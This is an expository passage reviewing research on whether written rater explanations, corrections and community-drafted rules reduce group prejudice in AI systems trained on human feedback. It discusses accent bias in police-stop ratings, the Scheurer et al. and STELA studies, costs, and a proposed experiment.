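Raters scored officers about 1.4 points lower when they perceived a foreign accent. This estimate adjusts for the other perceived characteristics of officers and drivers, and it is more than twice as large as the gaps between groups of raters in how they scored officers. The raters may have been prejudiced, or the officers may have explained themselves less clearly. If few officers had such an accent, a handful of bad stops could also have produced the result.

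Written reasons could help a researcher decide between these explanations. Suppose raters write that an officer with an accent interrupted the driver and never explained the stop. Others can check both claims against the recording, which they could not do with a score of 2 alone. If the claims are false, or if the same raters overlook the same behaviour in officers without an accent, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation.

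This works badly if raters hide their reasons or don't know them. Someone who dislikes an accent may write that the officer was "cold", and may sincerely believe it. The rubric could make this harder to notice, because it includes a lack of warmth but not a rater's dislike of accents. The judging model would record an acceptable reason, and training would teach the system to give that reason too. The resulting system might be more persuasive than one trained on scores alone, and just as prejudiced.

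Golazizian and colleagues checked whether the explanations agreed with the scores. They removed every direct mention of the score and asked five language models to guess it from the rest of the text. The models were right about 60% of the time, and their wrong guesses were usually off by one point. So the explanations were consistent with the scores, but an explanation invented to justify a score would also be consistent with it.

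A better check would keep the conversation the same and change only the feature that might provoke prejudice. Actors could record the same police stop with and without an accent, and different raters could judge each version. If raters give the accented officer lower scores and cite a lack of warmth, their explanations leave out the effect of the accent.

### Training on written corrections

Raters can also write what should change instead of explaining their score. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. An annotator described the most important shortcoming of a summary written by a model. A language model then wrote five revisions based on the comment and chose the one that seemed to use the comment best. The researchers then trained a model to produce the chosen revisions.

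After the model was trained on 5,000 examples, people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained directly on human-written summaries. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Using ordinary comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than training on corrections alone. Combining the two methods raised the preference rate to 50.8%, so the comments and comparisons seem to have contained different information.

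The chosen revisions fixed the main shortcoming 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the comment. The comments helped, but the model often failed to use them. These were GPT-3 models, and current models follow written instructions much more reliably.

A correction such as "don't assume the nurse is a woman" specifies exactly what to change, whereas a low score could refer to anything in the answer. But a model that follows comments well will also follow prejudiced ones. If an annotator writes that a job applicant's letter "sounds too foreign", the model will remove whatever it associates with foreigners. Scheurer and colleagues measured the quality of summaries, not whether their models treated groups differently.

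### Writing rules through group discussion

Raters usually judge outputs that a developer has chosen, using questions the developer has written. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, gave people more room to say what mattered to them. The researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, two each for women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

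Experts on hate speech suggested themes, and the researchers used a language model to generate conversations that were neither clearly harmless nor extremely offensive. Participants rated 6 to 9 of these conversations for appropriateness and wrote down their reasons. After a 90-minute discussion with a moderator, they rated each conversation again.

In the discussions, participants raised objections that a score could not have expressed. In one conversation, a chatbot said that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because they have less access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct", but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. In another, a chatbot told someone from rural Southeast Asia that five years as a software engineer had made them ineligible for a scholarship. One participant wanted the chatbot to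 say that it couldn't determine whether they were eligible and refer them to someone who could.

Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said. Bergman and colleagues then compared these community rules with the rules that developers had written for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. About 21% of the community rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% of Sparrow's rules and none of the rules for the other two. Rules about avoiding harm made up 11% of the community set and between 30% and 73% of the developers' sets.

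This doesn't mean the developers cared less about discrimination. The researchers filed some rules on equal treatment under human rights, a category that appeared in Claude's and Llama 2's rules but not in the community's. Participants had also just read conversations chosen to touch on prejudice against their own group, which would naturally make them think about impartiality.

All four communities wanted a rule that a chatbot should not favor people or show prejudice against them because of their group. A developer could make such a rule one of the limits that raters cannot outvote. But the communities' full set of rules would still need checking, because when the researchers consulted experts, they found some tension between what communities wanted and human rights or other legal considerations.

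Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, and they leave open whether community rules would reduce harm more than developers' rules do. Participants did not have to reach a consensus, so the researchers decided how to merge their comments. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes an alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps interview people about their values and reconcile the answers into a target that participants endorse. This gives participants more control over the result, but the model may influence the questions and the wording of the answers.

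### Cost and the extra judge

Written feedback has to be interpreted before it can become a reward. In the Los Angeles study, a language model identified which items an explanation mentioned, and in the Reddit experiment another selected a revision for how well it followed a comment. When Scheurer and colleagues tested these selections, people preferred the selected revision to a randomly chosen one only 56% of the time. In *STELA*, researchers interpreted the feedback.

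A model that interprets raters' written explanations can introduce a prejudice that the raters don't have. For example, language models were less accurate in African American English in Elle's tests, so an interpreting model might miss more of the points in explanations written in that dialect. A system trained with it would then learn less about what the raters who wrote them noticed. A developer can check for this by having people from each group label a sample of explanations and comparing their labels with the interpreting model's.

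Reasons also take more money and time to collect than scores. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their data and human evaluations, or about $8 for each of the 5,000 training examples. The Los Angeles team spent 18 months on annotation and produced 1,362 annotations of respect, whereas Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. A developer with a fixed budget must choose between scores from many people and fuller answers from a few. Scores are better for measuring how large a prejudice is and which groups share it, while fuller answers help explain what the scores might mean. One compromise is to collect scores from everyone and reasons from a random sample.

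### Does written feedback reduce prejudice in the trained system?

None of these studies shows that more detailed feedback reduces the prejudice a system copies. Golazizian and colleagues tested how well a model imitated its raters, so if the raters were prejudiced, a better model would reproduce their prejudice more faithfully. Botelho and colleagues found that a racial gap in customers' ratings closed, but this happened after the platform made its feedback less detailed, and they did not study a system trained on the ratings.

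To test the idea directly, a researcher could randomly divide raters into three groups and ask them all to judge the same recommendations of job applicants. One group would give only scores. The other two would also write reasons, but the researcher would include only one group's reasons in the training data. The researcher would then train several models on each group's feedback and measure how often swapping the applicants' names changed the models' recommendations.

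If having to explain a score makes people judge more fairly, both groups that wrote reasons should produce fairer models than the group that gave only scores. If the text itself helps, models trained on it should be fairer than models trained only on the scores of people who wrote reasons. If the text makes no difference, a developer could still ask raters for reasons but skip the work of turning them into rewards.
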